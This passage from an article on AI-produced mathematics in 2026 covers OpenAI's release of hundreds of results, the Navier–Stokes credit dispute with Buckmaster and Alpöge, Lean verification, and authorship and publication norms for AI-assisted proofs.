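The count of formal proofs comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. Buzzard later found that some of the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem of its paper, so the number of fully checked results is probably lower.

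The release was more open than the one in August, for which OpenAI had published no prompts, as far as the Spanish expert knew. But the ten published sets of prompts cover less than 3 percent of the 372 groups of results, so outsiders can barely test the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

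AGMAI allows a lab to release a paper without a formal proof if the lab clearly states how much of the paper Lean has checked. OpenAI warned in its repository that some results without formal proofs "could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a page on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes this warning, sorts 188 of the released papers by subject, and marks the groups that have Lean code. Someone outside the company therefore had to do part of the work of making the release usable.

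### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A month earlier, OpenAI's most famous result had led to a dispute over how the company came to work on the problem. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted closely related results that he and Alpöge obtained with AI models, and a statement about his dealings with OpenAI.

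Their three results are about relatives of the Navier–Stokes equations, including the Euler equations. In each case, the flow breaks down under a smooth force. The force must be smooth because one that became infinite at some point could cause the breakdown by itself. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found breakdowns with rougher forces, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea.

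Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result, on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker friction, because Lean hadn't finished checking it. Fortnow (2026), in *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable proof. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers, called the one on the Euler equations "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure to publish.

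OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and it set the model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI says it suggested the smoothness and breakdown versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents.

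The agents also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and showed that solutions of the Euler equations can break down without any outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet shown. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding agent Codex to combine the most useful ideas from different groups. They finished on 5 September, after producing about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

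The two sides differ on how they came into contact. OpenAI says it reached out after Lean had verified its proof on 6 September, to offer a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. By Buckmaster's account, he had emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, mentioning Alpöge but not the problem, and was asked that day for details "to avoid competing". Two calls followed on 6 September. Buckmaster says the company proposed that he write up its Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge as an author, and that he refused.

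He also says that the company first told him the model had simply received the problem statement. During the calls, he learned that a team had been involved and had started with other problems. OpenAI's published account matches this later description, since it describes changing the prompts and moving agents between problems.

OpenAI says that rumours prompted its effort, so some information certainly passed between the two sides. Even a rumour with no mathematics in it is useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth spending millions on. OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

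Both teams could also draw on the same published ideas. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster considered OpenAI's choice of the version with a force a "bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else who was working on it. But the choice is weak evidence of a leak, because the official problem includes that version and a company that tries every version will try this one.

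Private drafts raise a harder question, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had put theirs into Codex throughout the project. According to Buckmaster, as reported in Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the model had access to their prompts but didn't answer a question about training. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

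The next evening, the company went further, telling the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period includes the breakthrough on the Euler equations, which Buckmaster dates to 15 August, but not the earlier part of a project that had lasted most of a year. The statement also doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

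Buckmaster himself dates OpenAI's offers to share priority to the day before he published his statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* therefore makes a poor argument when it suggests that a company would not usually make such offers if it considered an allegation baseless. The article is right that Lean can't show where an idea came from. Only someone with access to OpenAI's training records and prompts could check the company's denial. Until such checks exist, people with unpublished ideas should at least find out whether a product uses their conversations for training, and switch that off if they can.

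### Who can be an author

The paper with OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem listed only "OpenAI" as its author. One argument for this is that if no employee had the idea, it would be dishonest to credit one as the author. Another is that a company can correct mistakes, as OpenAI did in October.

An author's usual duties are harder for a company to carry out. According to AGMAI, mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand the argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. When a paper is important, its authors also give talks and answer questions. Alper and colleagues write that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. A company is not an automated system, but a reader who sees only its name on a paper doesn't know whom to ask about a particular lemma.

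AGMAI's solution depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody does, the lab has to publish the technical details and help pay for efforts to understand it. This makes the lab responsible but doesn't settle whether it counts as the author.

Liam Price, a hobbyist, can't verify the proofs he gets from chatbots, so AGMAI's description of an author would exclude him from the paper on problem 1196. The Harvard participants suggest specifying what each person did, such as investigation, validation or writing, as laboratory scientists do. Price could then take credit for the prompt, and the number theorists could take responsibility for the proof. If a paper doesn't separate the roles, the participants expect its authors to collectively understand it in detail, and they say neither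 Lean nor an AI checker replaces that responsibility.

### Submission rules and registries

Archives and publishers began to set rules on AI use before chatbots could write research-level proofs. In January 2023 arXiv told authors to report any significant use of generative AI and not to list an AI tool as an author. It also reminded them that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however it was produced. The same month, Springer Nature, whose journals include *Inventiones Mathematicae*, barred AI tools from authorship and required authors to disclose their use. These policies change, so it is best to read the current version before submitting.

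Holding people responsible for the proofs they sign doesn't stop them from signing proofs they don't understand. Online communities have dealt with this more directly, with the Lean community's guidelines for announcing a proof and the reports of literature searches on Bloom's site.

Tao's Palomar registry is a place to record Lean-verified results outside any single company's release. AGMAI wants repositories of this kind to give each result a permanent, citable identifier, record every later change and, ideally, allow comments. Palomar can't accept most of OpenAI's October manuscripts unless somebody formalises them.

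AGMAI also wants Lean releases to include a challenge file for comparator, along with data linking each written theorem to its formal version. These links could make it easier to find differences like those between OpenAI's written and formal Navier–Stokes proofs.

### Whether mass release helps mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the October release outright. It called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice, which opens by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. But AGMAI also says that a lab with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible, so keeping the results secret once OpenAI had them would also have gone against its advice.

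Avigad and colleagues object mainly to publishing AI results in a form that nobody can use. Their example is from February, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres that another team was already working on. That team found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than starting again, so it threw the code away. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's unit distance result and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function, because other mathematicians have since built on both.

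An unreadable proof can also discourage people from working on a problem. If a company says it has solved a student's thesis problem, the student may abandon the problem, even if the proof later turns out to be wrong or offers no insight. The Harvard participants want departments to value independent proofs and partial progress even when an AI result overlaps with them. They also suggest that, for now, job applicants could leave future plans out of their research statements.

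The best evidence that the October release helped is Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis, which begins on the day of the release and includes a method he had recognised in one of OpenAI's published results.
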